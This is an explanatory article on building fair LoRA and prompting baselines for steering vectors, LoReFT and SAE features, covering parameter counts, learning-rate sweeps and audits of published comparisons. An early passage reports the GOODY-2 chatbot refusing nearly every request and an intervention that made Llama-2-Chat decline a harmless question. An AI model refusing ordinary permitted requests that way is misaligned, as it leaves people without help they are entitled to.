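# Fair baselines for comparing representation interventions with LoRA and prompting

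## What is compared, and what has to be held equal

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular text. At every layer, each token has a vector of activations called its hidden representation. There are three ways to change how a trained model behaves. Prompting puts instructions in the input, finetuning changes the weights, and a representation intervention edits the activations while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged.

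Representation interventions came out of interpretability research, the study of what a model's internal numbers stand for, and they appeal partly because they train few parameters. *ReFT* (2024), which introduced representation finetuning, demonstrates this with five answers from GOODY-2, a chatbot that refuses nearly every request and justifies each refusal. The paper trained an intervention with 32,772 parameters on those answers, in under thirty seconds on one graphics processor, and used it to edit the activations of the chat model Llama-2-Chat. When asked whether people find poodles or doodles cuter, the edited model stressed the need for objectivity and declined to pick one.

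Researchers have published stronger claims than this, that a method with a few thousand trainable parameters matches or beats LoRA, the most common form of parameter-efficient finetuning, or that it matches a written prompt. How much to believe these claims depends heavily on how well the researchers built the LoRA or prompt baseline. The GOODY-2 demonstration compares the edited model with the untouched chat model and GOODY-2 itself. A LoRA trained on the same five answers might have done as well, and so might a one-sentence prompt telling the model to refuse everything. Researchers can leave out both comparisons in a demonstration, but not when they claim parity.

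### What each method does to the model

The hidden representation h of one token at one layer is a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

A steering vector is a fixed direction v, also d numbers long, which one adds to the activations at one or more layers:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the intervention, and the vector v is the same for every text. There are several ways to obtain v. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that puts many of these methods through the same test, calls the simplest one DiffMean. DiffMean subtracts the average activation over examples that do not show the behaviour from the average over examples that do. One can also subtract the activations of two contrasting prompts, or learn v by gradient descent so that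 the desired responses become more probable. In *AxBench*, α is the largest activation measured for that direction multiplied by a steering factor that the experimenter chooses.

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained without labels to split h into many features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another, the decoder direction, that writes it back into the activations. Steering with a feature usually means adding its decoder direction to h, which again gives h + αv. Some researchers instead clamp the feature, forcing its activation to a chosen value. Both methods require finding the right feature first, either from a short description that a language model wrote for it or by checking which feature best separates labelled examples.

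LoReFT, low-rank representation finetuning, makes an edit that depends on the text:

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here R is a learned matrix whose r rows have length one and are at right angles to each other. Rh gives the coordinates of the hidden representation h along those r directions. Wh + b gives the target values for those coordinates, where W is a second learned matrix of the same shape and b is a list of r numbers. The bracket is the difference between the target and current values, and Rᵀ maps it back into the space of h. The edit changes h only along those r directions. *ReFT* applies it at only a few positions, typically the first and last tokens of the prompt, and tunes the number of positions.

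AxBench added a related method, ReFT-r1, which learns a single vector w for both detecting a concept and steering toward it. The product h · w, with negative values set to zero, measures how strongly a token expresses the concept. During training, ReFT-r1 shifts h along w by the average of the k highest scores in the text. Once trained, w works as an ordinary steering vector.

LoRA, low-rank adaptation, acts on the weights. Take a weight matrix W that turns an input x into an output Wx. (This W belongs to the model and has nothing to do with the small W in LoReFT.) LoRA freezes it and adds a correction:

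Wx + (α/r)BAx

If W is m by n, then A is r by n and B is m by r, where the rank r is far smaller than both m and n. α is a scaling constant, unrelated to the steering strength above. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) notes that the finished correction can be added to W, after which the finetuned model runs no slower than the original.

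Prompting puts extra tokens before the user's request, and these influence the output through the model's normal computation. It trains no parameters and does not directly edit the model's representations. For the prompting baseline in AxBench, Wu and colleagues had a language model write instructions for each concept, then placed them before every test question.

The two trained families overlap more than their formulas suggest. *ReFT* points out that LoReFT without the subtraction of Rh and the right-angle constraint is in effect LoRA applied to hidden representations at chosen positions. A LoRA can also act much like a steering vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained a LoRA on a task in which the model must use a fact that its training data imply without stating, and then extracted a single direction from the changes that the LoRA made to the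 activations. Added as a steering vector, that direction matched the LoRA at early layers, though its results varied more and generalised less well. The match suggests that the LoRA had learned something close to a vector on that task. Finding the vector still required training the LoRA first.

### Counting parameters on one model

A steering vector has d parameters per layer. LoReFT has 2rd + r parameters, counting R, W and b. LoRA has r(m + n) parameters for each m by n matrix it modifies. In Llama-2-7B, the attention query and value matrices in each layer are both 4,096 by 4,096, so a LoRA of rank r adds 8,192r parameters to each. The table lists parameter counts for some configurations.

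| Configuration on Llama-2-7B | Trainable parameters | Multiple of one steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, one layer | 4,096 | 1 |
| Steering vector, all 32 layers | 131,072 | 32 |
| LoReFT, rank 1, one layer | 8,193 | 2 |
| LoReFT, rank 4, one layer | 32,772 | 8 |
| LoReFT, rank 8, all 32 layers | 2,097,408 | 512 |
| LoRA, rank 1, one matrix | 8,192 | 2 |
| LoRA, rank 8, one matrix | 65,536 | 16 |
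| LoRA, rank 1, query and value in all layers | 524,288 | 128 |
| LoRA, rank 8, query and value in all layers | 4,194,304 | 1,024 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 1,024 (2 × 8 × 64). The 2 comes from the method, because each unit of rank in LoRA needs one vector to read and one to write, while a steering vector only writes. The researcher chooses the other two factors, the rank (8) and the number of matrices (64). The smallest LoRA in the table and the smallest LoReFT differ by one parameter. Whether a method is "a thousand times smaller than LoRA" therefore depends mostly on which LoRA configuration the researcher chose.

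The same applies to the best-known ratio in this literature, the claim in *ReFT* that LoReFT needs 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. On the original LLaMA-7B, which has the same dimensions, the paper's main LoReFT configuration trained about 2.1 million parameters, equal to 0.031% of the model's weight count. The LoRA it was compared with trained about 56 million, or 0.826%. The rank-8 LoRA in the last row of the table would train about 0.06%, only twice as many as LoReFT. We can't tell from the ratio how well that smaller LoRA would have scored.

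LoRA's parameter count also varies widely on other models. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives about 2.5 million parameters at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32 on Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. Ordinary LoRA has a minimum, since even rank 1 on one matrix requires as many parameters as that matrix's height plus its width, but some variants go lower. LoRA-XS freezes the two outer matrices and trains only a small r-by-r matrix between them, which on the same model comes to 196 parameters at rank 1 and about 200,000 at rank 32. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further with TinyLoRA. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for correct answers, and brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, by training only 13 parameters. All these methods change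 weights, so a tiny parameter count is not unique to editing activations.

The parameter count also doesn't measure how much an edit can do. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning to reach the same performance. *ReFT* tested memorisation by simplifying LoReFT to one direction and one constant, 4,097 parameters in all, applying it to the last token of a prompt, and training it to make LLaMA-7B recite *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. At most layers the model reproduced the first 2,048 tokens without error. When random tokens replaced the book, the limit was 128. The book was most likely in the model's training data already, so the edit only had to trigger recall. The model can probably also already refuse requests or write cheerfully, so a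 small edit that elicits such behaviour is less surprising than the parameter count makes it look.

It is less clear how many trained parameters to count for an SAE feature. The experimenter trains nothing for the new behaviour and only selects a direction from a finished dictionary. But a dictionary of 16,384 features for a model of width 4,096 has about 134 million trained parameters in its two main matrices. Whether to count them depends on whether the dictionary already exists and will serve many behaviours. A comparison should give the count both with and without the dictionary.

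### What a comparison can hold equal

Parameters are one of six things that an experimenter can equalise, but labelled data often matter more. In AxBench, each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive. DiffMean used all of them, LoRA and LoReFT trained only on the positive half, and the prompt writer saw only a description of the concept. These differences are legitimate because the methods take different inputs, but they mean that "same data" can refer to the same pool being available or to the same examples being used. If a steering method learns from labelled examples, a fair comparison lets the prompt writer see them too and also tests prompts that include a few of them.

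The number of tuning trials, meaning how many configurations of each method the experimenter ran before reporting one, also has to be equal. Using identical settings for every method would be unfair, because the settings suit some methods better than others. In two of the training set-ups in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), the learning rate (the size of each training step) was 5,000 and 20,000 times larger for steering vectors than for LoRA. At a shared rate, at least one of the two would have been badly trained. The methods can share a tuning budget instead, and *ReFT* calls for comparisons in which each method receives the same computation or time for tuning. The count should include less obvious trials, such as the steering factors and layers tried, the features inspected and the drafts of the prompt.

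A fair comparison picks each method's best configuration on held-out data, freezes it, and scores it once on separate test data. AxBench does this for the steering factor, trying 14 values for each concept, choosing among them on half of the test instructions, and reporting the score on the other half. If it had chosen and reported on the same instructions, every steering method's score would have been inflated by taking the best of 14 values, while prompting, which has no steering factor to tune, would have gained nothing. According to *ReFT*, a considerable share of papers on parameter-efficient finetuning tune directly on test sets.

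A solid argument for representation interventions over prompting is that they can add less computation and memory use when the model runs. A prompt is part of the model's input on every query. One example from Wu and colleagues, which asks for positive sentiments, is about eighty words long, and the model must process all of them through every layer before it reaches the question. An operator can store the result and reuse it, which reduces the computation, but the tokens still occupy memory and later tokens still attend to them. A steering vector requires 4,096 additions per token at each layer where it acts. LoRA adds no computation once it is folded into the weights. LoReFT cannot be folded in and needs additional code that interrupts the model's computation, but if it edits only prompt tokens, this happens once per query and not at every generated word. For a busy service, these differences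 may be enough to decide between methods that score alike. To judge whether they make up for a lower score, the reader needs to know how much lower it is.

Finally, every method has to be evaluated with the same questions, the same scorer and the same way of sampling text. Wu and colleagues observe that work on steering often adds a penalty for repeated words when sampling, which changes the scores of different methods by different amounts. They leave it out because ordinary users do not set one. The scorer also has to detect when an intervention makes responses worse. In AxBench, a larger steering factor always made responses less relevant to the instruction. A test that measures only the target behaviour will therefore favour the method that steers most strongly, even if it no longer answers the question.

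### Equal size, or each method at its best

Holding all six equal at once is usually impossible and not always desirable. Which ones to hold equal depends on the purpose of the comparison. Two purposes are common, and papers often conflate them.

Giving methods equal numbers of parameters tests whether a small set of trainable values works better on activations or on weights. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) makes this comparison in image and video generators rather than language models. To recover the improvement that reinforcement learning had produced, it fitted steering vectors and a LoRA of the same size to the same samples for the same number of updates. It detected no difference on three models, meaning that the 95% interval around the difference included zero. This does not show that the methods are equal unless the interval is also narrow.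 On a fourth model, the video generator Wan2.1, the vectors recovered 111.9% of the improvement and the LoRA 69.7%. Even at equal size, the better method depended on the task. When the task was to teach a model the appearance of new people and objects from example images, the LoRA recovered more than the vectors.

Someone choosing a tool needs to know instead how each method does at its best. For that comparison, each method should have the rank, layers and learning rate that suit it, and there is no need to correct for LoRA's extra parameters. At two bytes per number, the four-million-parameter LoRA in the table takes up about 8 megabytes and the steering vector 8 kilobytes, while the model takes up more than 13 gigabytes. The difference is negligible for one behaviour, but it matters for ten thousand custom personas, which would take up 84 gigabytes as LoRAs and 82 megabytes as steering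 vectors. Prompting can be included only when methods are compared at their best, because a prompt has no trainable parameters to match.

Some papers mix the two designs openly. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) matches most of its baselines to the size of its own steering method, 0.04% of the model, but gives LoRA 0.45% on the grounds that LoRA degrades markedly at lower ranks. This is fair to LoRA, but a tie would show only that the new method does as well as a LoRA eleven times its size. It would not show how a smaller LoRA would have done with its learning rate retuned for that size.

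Matching the methods at a single parameter count is likely to favour one of them. Matching at 8,000 parameters limits LoRA to rank 1 on one matrix. Matching at several million forces a representation intervention into high ranks or many layers, and *ReFT* advises that a higher rank often brings no gain. Lee and colleagues, who compared variants of LoRA, left out those with far fewer parameters because large differences in size make a direct comparison hard to interpret. Where computing time allows, it is better to run each method at several sizes, retune it at each one, and compare the curves of performance against size. These show how the methods compare at equal size and where each one peaks.

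### Four common faults

The most common fault is a poorly tuned LoRA baseline. Experimenters spend weeks on their own method, then give LoRA one run at a default learning rate or copy its score from an earlier paper. Lee and colleagues audited 64 papers on LoRA variants and found learning-rate tuning in fewer than 30% of them. A poorly tuned baseline makes almost any new method look good, and readers can't detect the problem from a table of results unless the paper also reports what the experimenters tried.

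Papers that grow out of the finetuning literature tend to omit a prompting baseline and compare only against other finetuning methods, even when the target is a tone, persona or topic that a user could ask for in a prompt. In AxBench, prompting outperformed every other method on average, which is reason enough to insist on including it.

The other two faults concern chance. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights, the order of the data and the sampled text, and two runs that differ only in their seed can score differently. With one run per method, a reader cannot tell whether the higher-scoring method is better or just had a lucky seed. Small test sets are most misleading when a paper claims that two methods perform equally well. On 50 test prompts, a gap of four percentage points is a difference of only two answers, so methods that differ substantially in performance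 will often get similar scores.

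## Tuning the LoRA baseline

The learning rate affects a LoRA baseline's score more than any other setting. In one sweep by Lee and colleagues, a LoRA on Llama-2-7B averaged 35.7% accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems at a learning rate of 0.00063. At 0.0011, less than twice as high, it got nothing right. The other settings are the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each update), the rank, the scaling constant α, the choice of weight matrices and the length of training. Any of them can weaken a baseline, and several do so mainly by changing which learning rate is best.

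### Why methods need different learning rates

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model reproduces its training examples. In plain gradient descent, each step moves the trainable parameters θ against the slope of the loss, g, by an amount that the learning rate η sets:

θ → θ − ηg

Suppose there is only one parameter and the loss is ½λθ², with its minimum at zero. The curvature λ is the rate at which the slope changes. The slope is λθ, so one step gives

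θ → (1 − ηλ)θ

At η = 1/λ, a single step reaches the minimum. At much smaller learning rates, θ approaches zero slowly and may still be far from it when training ends. Between 1/λ and 2/λ, each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it, and above 2/λ each step ends further away, so training diverges. A real model has millions of trainable parameters and a different curvature in every direction, but it usually has one learning rate for all of them. The largest curvature, λ_max, therefore limits the learning rate, and the best rate is roughly proportional to 1/λ_max.

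The curvature depends on the method as well as the task. LoRA trains two matrices, A and B, but the model's output depends on their product BA. When the entries of A are large, a small change to B changes the product a lot, which makes the loss steeper and more sharply curved. Ordinary LoRA starts with B at zero and small random numbers in A, while a variant called PiSSA starts both matrices from the largest components of the pretrained weights. Lee and colleagues measured λ_max for the query matrices of Qwen3-0.6B at the start of training. It was about ten times higher for PiSSA than for LoRA, and the best learning rate was ten times lower. For OLoRA and LoRA-GA, two other variants with unusual starting points, the curvature was up to 100 times higher than for LoRA and the best learning rate 18 times lower.

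The argument is a better guide to which method needs the smaller learning rate than to how much smaller it should be. Real losses are not quadratic, and researchers usually train LoRA with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter. The measurements also cover only the start of training. Still, any method trained by gradient descent, including a learned steering vector or LoReFT, has its own curvature, so there is no reason to expect one learning rate to suit both it and LoRA. DiffMean has no learning rate to tune because it involves no training.

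### An audit of 64 papers

Lee and colleagues audited 64 papers that each propose a variant of LoRA and compare it with the original. Fifty-four had appeared at major conferences or in journals, and ten were preprints. They counted the original LoRA's learning rate or batch size as tuned if the paper tried at least three values, and its rank as tuned if the paper tried at least two. Values tried only on the new variant did not count.

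By this standard, 46 papers used a fixed learning rate and 18 tuned it. Two tuned the batch size, and only one, the paper on a variant called FourierFT, tuned all three settings. The audit is strict in that it counts the LoRA-GA paper as untuned even though it tried two learning rates, 1e-5 and 5e-5. It also counts as untuned any paper that tuned only on RoBERTa, a smaller model of a different design. The audit is lenient in that it counts many papers as tuned that gave only their best result, so a reader can't tell whether the range they searched contained LoRA's best rate.

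### What happens when every method gets a sweep

Lee and colleagues then ran the comparison that most of these papers had skipped. They trained LoRA and nine variants on open models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights, using tasks in mathematics, programming, commonsense questions and instruction following. They tried four learning rates per factor of ten, up to 16 in all, and chose ranges that contained each method's best rate. For some combinations of model and task, they also varied the batch size from 16 to 512 and the rank from 4 to 256. They kept the other settings fixed, with one pass over the data, α equal to the rank, and adapters on every linear layer except the final output layer.

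The table below shows results for two of the methods the paper used to train Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on mathematics at rank 128 and batch size 64. Scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 9.12 | 13.67 | PiSSA by 4.55 |
| 6.3e-5 | 13.23 | 18.11 | PiSSA by 4.88 |
| 2e-4 | 17.54 | **20.68** | PiSSA by 3.14 |
| 3.6e-4 | 19.73 | 20.59 | PiSSA by 0.86 |
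| 6.3e-4 | **20.46** | 19.11 | LoRA by 1.35 |
| 1.1e-3 | 19.83 | 15.53 | LoRA by 4.30 |
| 2e-3 | 13.33 | 9.57 | LoRA by 3.76 |

Comparing PiSSA with LoRA at a single fixed learning rate can be misleading. At 2e-5, PiSSA scores 13.67 and LoRA scores 9.12, so PiSSA looks 50% better. At 1.1e-3, PiSSA looks like a failure. With each method at its own best rate, the scores are 20.68 and 20.46, a difference much smaller than the standard deviation across the three runs, which is about 0.8 for each method.

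The other models gave similar results. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. LoRA-GA came second, 0.02 points behind the leader, and did best at a learning rate of about 1.1e-5. LoRA scored 43.07 at that rate, compared with 49.60 at its own best rate. A comparison at LoRA-GA's best rate would have shown it at least 6.5 points ahead of LoRA, but tuning LoRA's rate as well reduces the lead to less than a point.

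Lee and colleagues summarise the gaps between tuned methods as 1 to 2%, which slightly understates the largest ones. On programming tasks, the methods differed by up to 2.15 points on Gemma-3-1B at rank 4, and LoRA beat PiSSA by 2.65 points on Llama-2-7B at rank 32. The Llama figures come from single runs, so chance may account for part of that gap. No variant stays ahead of LoRA across tasks and ranks on either model.

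The learning rate also matters less on some tasks. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on general instructions and tested how strictly it followed new ones, LoRA scored between 26.6 and 28.2 at every rate from 2e-6 to 6.3e-4, and collapsed only at 2e-3. Finetuning barely changed performance on that test, so careful tuning hardly mattered. An experimenter has to sweep the learning rate to find out whether a task is like this.

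### Batch size and a second study of variants

In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026; a different team from Lee and colleagues) traced conflicting results for two LoRA variants to batch size. PiSSA starts from the largest components of the pretrained weights and MiLoRA from the smallest, yet each method's original paper reported gains over LoRA on what look like identical benchmarks. Lee and Lee trained all three methods on Llama-2-7B with 100,000 mathematics examples, sweeping the learning rate at each batch size. PiSSA did better than MiLoRA at large batch sizes and worse at small ones, and the original MiLoRA paper had used smaller batches than the PiSSA paper. Ordinary LoRA, at its own best batch size, beat both. Batch size changed accuracy by more than 10%, even with the learning rate swept each time.

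This seems to conflict with the Gemma-3-1B results of Lee and colleagues, where LoRA peaked at 20.00, 20.46 and 20.32 for batch sizes of 16, 64 and 128. The damage probably occurs at larger batch sizes, since Lee and colleagues found that the best achievable score began to fall at 256. With a fixed amount of data, a larger batch also means fewer updates, so some of the drop may come from undertraining. Both studies support keeping the batch small or medium and using the tuning runs to find a good learning rate.

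What counts as medium depends on how much data there is. Lee and Lee found that LoRA tolerated larger batches as the training set grew from 25,000 to 200,000 examples, while changing the rank from 32 to 256 or the model from 7 to 13 billion weights made little difference. They support this with a simplified regression problem, in which a standard estimate of the useful batch size comes to

rN/(r − 2)

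for N examples and rank r. The estimate grows in proportion to N and hardly depends on r once r is large: the factor r/(r − 2) is 1.07 at rank 32 and 1.01 at rank 256. At rank 4 it is 2, however, and at ranks 1 and 2 the formula does not apply. Comparisons with representation interventions often use exactly these small ranks, along with training sets of a few dozen examples, so the finding that rank hardly matters may not carry over to them. The dependence on N probably does, and it favours small batches.

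The best learning rate also depends on the batch size. In the Gemma-3-1B runs, LoRA's best rate was 2e-4 at a batch size of 16, 6.3e-4 at 64 and 1.1e-3 at 128. If an experimenter increases the batch size to fill a larger GPU but keeps the same learning rate, the baseline is no longer tuned.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) covered more methods and more kinds of task. It tested 20 published variants in over 3,000 experiments on language tasks and image classification, with extensive sweeps of the settings. It too found that scores depended far more on the learning rate than on other settings, and that a properly configured LoRA matched or surpassed most of the variants.

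### Exceptions, and how far the findings reach

Some LoRA variants may still offer real improvements. Lee and colleagues point to LoRA-One, which initializes its adapters from the gradient of the loss on the task's data. Its original paper reported a gain of about 2% on Llama after full sweeps of the learning rate. That paper is one of the two in the audit that also tuned the LoRA baseline's batch size, so its claim deserves more credit than most. Some small advantages also depend on rank. On Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points in mathematics at ranks of 32 and below, but led by 0.33 at rank 256. A variant may also have benefits that accuracy does not measure, such as preserving more of what the model knew before finetuning.

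Both studies compare LoRA only with its own variants, not with steering vectors, SAE features or LoReFT. Lee and colleagues leave representation finetuning to future work and suggest that it might bring gains that further LoRA variants will not. Applying either study's results to representation interventions is therefore an inference. The warning about weak baselines carries over directly, because a LoRA trained at the wrong learning rate scores too low whatever it is compared with. The finding that all methods peak at about the same level is much less safe to apply. The variants all change the same weights, most of them through a trained low-rank product like LoRA's, which is a good reason to expect similar peaks. That reason doesn't apply to steering vectors, which could fall well short of a tuned LoRA or beat it.

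### Which matrices to adapt

Each layer of a language model has attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later papers did the same. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives good evidence that this weakens the baseline. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, with the learning rate swept separately for each condition, LoRA on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than LoRA on the feed-forward matrices alone, and adapting both did no better than adapting the feed-forward matrices alone. The ordering was the same on a Qwen3 model that splits its feed-forward layers among many specialised parts, on a small set of reasoning examples, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics.

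Attention-only LoRA at rank 256 performed worse than feed-forward LoRA at rank 128, even though it had slightly more parameters (about 250 million versus 240 million), so a difference in parameter count does not explain the result. Thinking Machines tentatively suggests that, early in finetuning, the layers with the most parameters have the most influence on how training on one example changes the model's predictions on others. If so, LoRA can behave like full finetuning, which updates every weight, only if it adapts those layers.

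The supervised experiments, however, compared final loss, not performance on test questions. A lower loss does not necessarily mean a better rating from an LLM judge asked whether a response is about the right topic. Until someone repeats the experiment on steering tasks, attention-only LoRA is best treated as a baseline that may well be too weak.

A better-placed LoRA can have about the same number of parameters. On Llama-2-7B, a rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices in all layers trains 4.2 million parameters. The three feed-forward matrices in each layer have dimensions 4,096 and 11,008, so a rank-3 LoRA on all of them trains 4.3 million. An experimenter matching a representation intervention of that size could use either configuration, but the feed-forward one is likely to be harder to beat.

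Newer work suggests that the rule depends on the type of model. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) tested two hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers that carry a running summary of the text. LoRA on the attention pathway matched or beat LoRA on the whole model with five to ten times fewer parameters. Adapting the recurrent layers lowered accuracy by up to 14.8 percentage points in the model that placed the two kinds of layer one after another, but raised it by up to 8.6 points in the model that ran them side by side.

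*Auto-Features* (2026), which trained models to pick out car features in text, compared two LoRA placements on another hybrid, Qwen3.5-4B. LoRA on all 200 linear modules scored 64.54%, and a version that skipped the recurrent-style layers' own projections scored 64.49% with 30% fewer parameters. The test used only one split of the data. Both versions adapted the feed-forward matrices in every layer, so the near-equal scores are consistent with the result from Thinking Machines. For an ordinary transformer, adapters on all linear layers are the sensible default. On a hybrid, the experimenter should also try a version that skips the recurrent layers' own projections, with its own learning-rate sweep.

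### Rank, scaling and training length

A LoRA needs a high enough rank to store what it learns from the training data. Thinking Machines trained LoRAs with ranks from 1 to 512 and found that low-rank ones learned as fast as full finetuning up to a certain number of steps, then more slowly. The same article gives two rules of thumb for roughly estimating the required rank: a network can store about two bits per parameter, and a dataset contains at most about one bit per token.

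By this estimate, a typical steering task needs little capacity. The 72 positive examples that AxBench provides for a concept would contain about 7,200 bits if each were 100 tokens long. A rank-1 LoRA on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 parameters, enough for about 16,000 bits at two bits per parameter. Reaching two bits per parameter takes very long training, so the real margin is smaller, but a LoRA that does badly on such a task probably has a problem other than its rank. Reinforcement learning requires even less capacity per example. If each attempt yields one bit (right or wrong), 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA on all of Llama-3.1-8B has about three million parameters, and Thinking Machines found that rank 1 matched full finetuning in this setting.

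Rank makes a visible difference on larger supervised tasks. In the sweeps by Lee and colleagues, LoRA's best mathematics score on Llama-2-7B rose from 32.9 at rank 8 to 34.6 at rank 32 and 35.9 at rank 128. A paper that compares its method with a rank-8 LoRA on a task like this uses a baseline three points below the best one available.

Whether the learning rate must change with rank depends on the scaling constant α. LoRA's correction is (α/r)BA, where BA is a sum of r terms, one for each unit of rank. If α is fixed, dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the first updates are about the same size at every rank. Thinking Machines fixed α at 32 and found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. If α equals r, as in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, α/r is always 1, so a higher rank means larger updates. In their LoRA runs on Qwen3-0.6B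 with a batch size of 64, the best learning rate accordingly fell from 6.3e-4 at rank 8 to 2e-4 at rank 128.

This may be why the literature disagrees on the point. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the observation that the best learning rate shifts whenever the adapter changes size, and derives how the rate should change with rank. Running a new sweep at each rank is the safe choice, and fixing α at 32 makes it more likely that the same range will contain the best learning rate.

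Tuning α as well as the learning rate adds little. Raising either one makes the early updates larger, and theoretical work that Lee and colleagues cite treats tuning one as equivalent to tuning the other. But α can still make a comparison unfair if it differs between methods that share a learning rate. The MiLoRA paper used the same learning rate for all three methods but set α/r to 2 for the LoRA baseline and to 1 for MiLoRA and PiSSA, so the steps were not equal.

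*Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) shows that rank and scaling can matter much less than the learning rate. The paper proposes DomLoRA, which concentrates the adapter on the modules that contribute most, and tests it on Llama-3.1-8B. The average score stayed between 61.7 and 62.8 across ranks, with α set to twice the rank, but fell from 62.8 to 56.4 when the learning rate was raised from 2e-5 to 2e-4.

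The best learning rate also depends on training length. At 2e-5, the LoRA in the Gemma-3-1B table is mostly undertrained, because each step is too small for one pass over the data to change it much. Short runs therefore favour whichever method learns fastest at the chosen rate. LoRA also needs a higher rate in short runs because it learns slowly at first: B starts at zero, and changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times the best rate for full finetuning, with preliminary evidence for about fifteen times in runs of under 100 steps. Many steering comparisons are that short. For example, 72 examples at a batch size of 8 give nine updates per pass, or 90 in ten passes.

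Training for longer is not always better, either. In *Auto-Features*, increasing training from three passes to five lowered the test score from 64.5% to 63.0%. The number of passes is therefore another setting to choose on held-out data. An experimenter can do this with little compute by saving and scoring copies of the model during a run, provided the learning rate stays constant. If the rate decays over the run, a copy saved halfway is not equivalent to a complete run of half the length.

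### A minimum sweep

A sweep can cover a wide enough range and still be too coarse. If an experimenter had tried only learning rates of 2e-5, 2e-4 and 2e-3 on Gemma-3-1B, both LoRA and PiSSA would have scored best at 2e-4, the middle value, and PiSSA would have led by 3.14 points. The sweep would count as tuning under the audit's definition, but nearly all of that lead would come from missing LoRA's peak, which lies between two of the tested values.

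Five learning rates spaced about a factor of three apart, from 2e-5 to 2e-3, would have hit both peaks exactly. That is partly luck, because the same spacing starting at 1.1e-5 would have missed the LoRA peak by 0.63 points and the PiSSA peak by 0.09. An error of that size is tolerable when a paper claims a gap of several points, but too large when it claims that two methods are equal. For a claim of equality, it is worth adding the rates on either side of the best one.

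A reasonable minimum for tuning one LoRA configuration is to try five learning rates, each about three times the last, with one run per rate scored on held-out data. A good centre for the range is ten times a learning rate known to work for full finetuning of the same model. If the best rate is the lowest or highest tried, the experimenter extends the range in that direction until the score falls. Two more runs at the best rate, with new seeds, give three runs to report. This makes seven runs, or eight or nine if the range needs extending. The batch size can stay at 16 or 32 for small datasets, and α can stay at 32.

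Most comparisons with a representation intervention need two LoRA configurations, one close to the intervention's size and one with adapters on all linear layers at a generous rank. Tuning both doubles the number of runs to 14 for each model and task, whereas Lee and colleagues used 108 runs per method for their Gemma-3-1B grid of twelve learning rates, three batch sizes and three seeds. On a few hundred examples, 14 LoRA runs take little compute. A benchmark with hundreds of separate concepts would multiply the number of runs, but the experimenter can tune on a few concepts set aside for tuning and use the chosen settings for the rest.

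### Signs of an untuned baseline

If a paper reports the range of learning rates it tried, readers can check whether LoRA's best one is at the edge without rerunning the experiments. If it is, the true peak may lie outside the range. On Gemma-3-1B, a sweep that stopped at 1.1e-4 would have given LoRA a score of 15.65 and PiSSA a score of 19.52. Both scores were still rising at that point, but higher learning rates would have added nearly five points for LoRA and about one for PiSSA.

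More often the paper gives no range, only a single learning rate or a remark that the settings follow earlier work. Those settings may have suited a different model, batch size or α. The reader can at least compare the rate with published sweeps on the same model. Lee and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rates for mathematics on Llama-2-7B were between 2e-4 and 2e-3, depending on rank and batch size. In each of those sweeps, LoRA scored at least six points lower at 2e-5 than at its best rate, so a paper that trained a similar LoRA at 2e-5 has probably understated LoRA's performance.

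A LoRA score that falls on a larger model is also suspicious, because the larger model in a family usually does better on the same task, and finetuning on the same data should not reverse this. If only the LoRA baseline gets worse, the experimenter may have reused the smaller model's learning rate. Thinking Machines swept 14 models and found that the best rate varies with a model's width, and changing the rate by a factor of two or less can take LoRA from its best score to zero. An unlucky seed or a scoring fault can also lower the score. Rerunning the larger model at a third of the learning rate is a quick way to check whether the rate is the cause.

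## Checking copied baseline scores: the case of LoReFT

Experimenters often don't train the LoRA baseline themselves. They use a copied baseline, a score that another team published earlier, and the settings behind it are in that team's paper or an earlier one. A 2026 paper on SAE features, checked in detail later, still does this. *ReFT* is a good case to practise on because it made a strong claim and documented its own tuning unusually well. It reported a saving in parameters and state-of-the-art results on three of four groups of tasks. The ReFT team trained LoReFT for all four groups but took every LoRA score from other papers.

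### Tracing a score to the run behind it

The procedure takes an afternoon and needs no computing:

1. Read the captions and footnotes of the results tables, where papers usually mark copied scores and name their source.
2. Open the source and compare the whole row digit by digit.
3. If the source copied the row too, go back until you reach the team that trained the model.
4. Write down the rank, the adapted matrices, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data, and how the team chose them.
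5. Compare the prompts, decoding, numerical precision and test data in the original paper with those in the paper you are checking.

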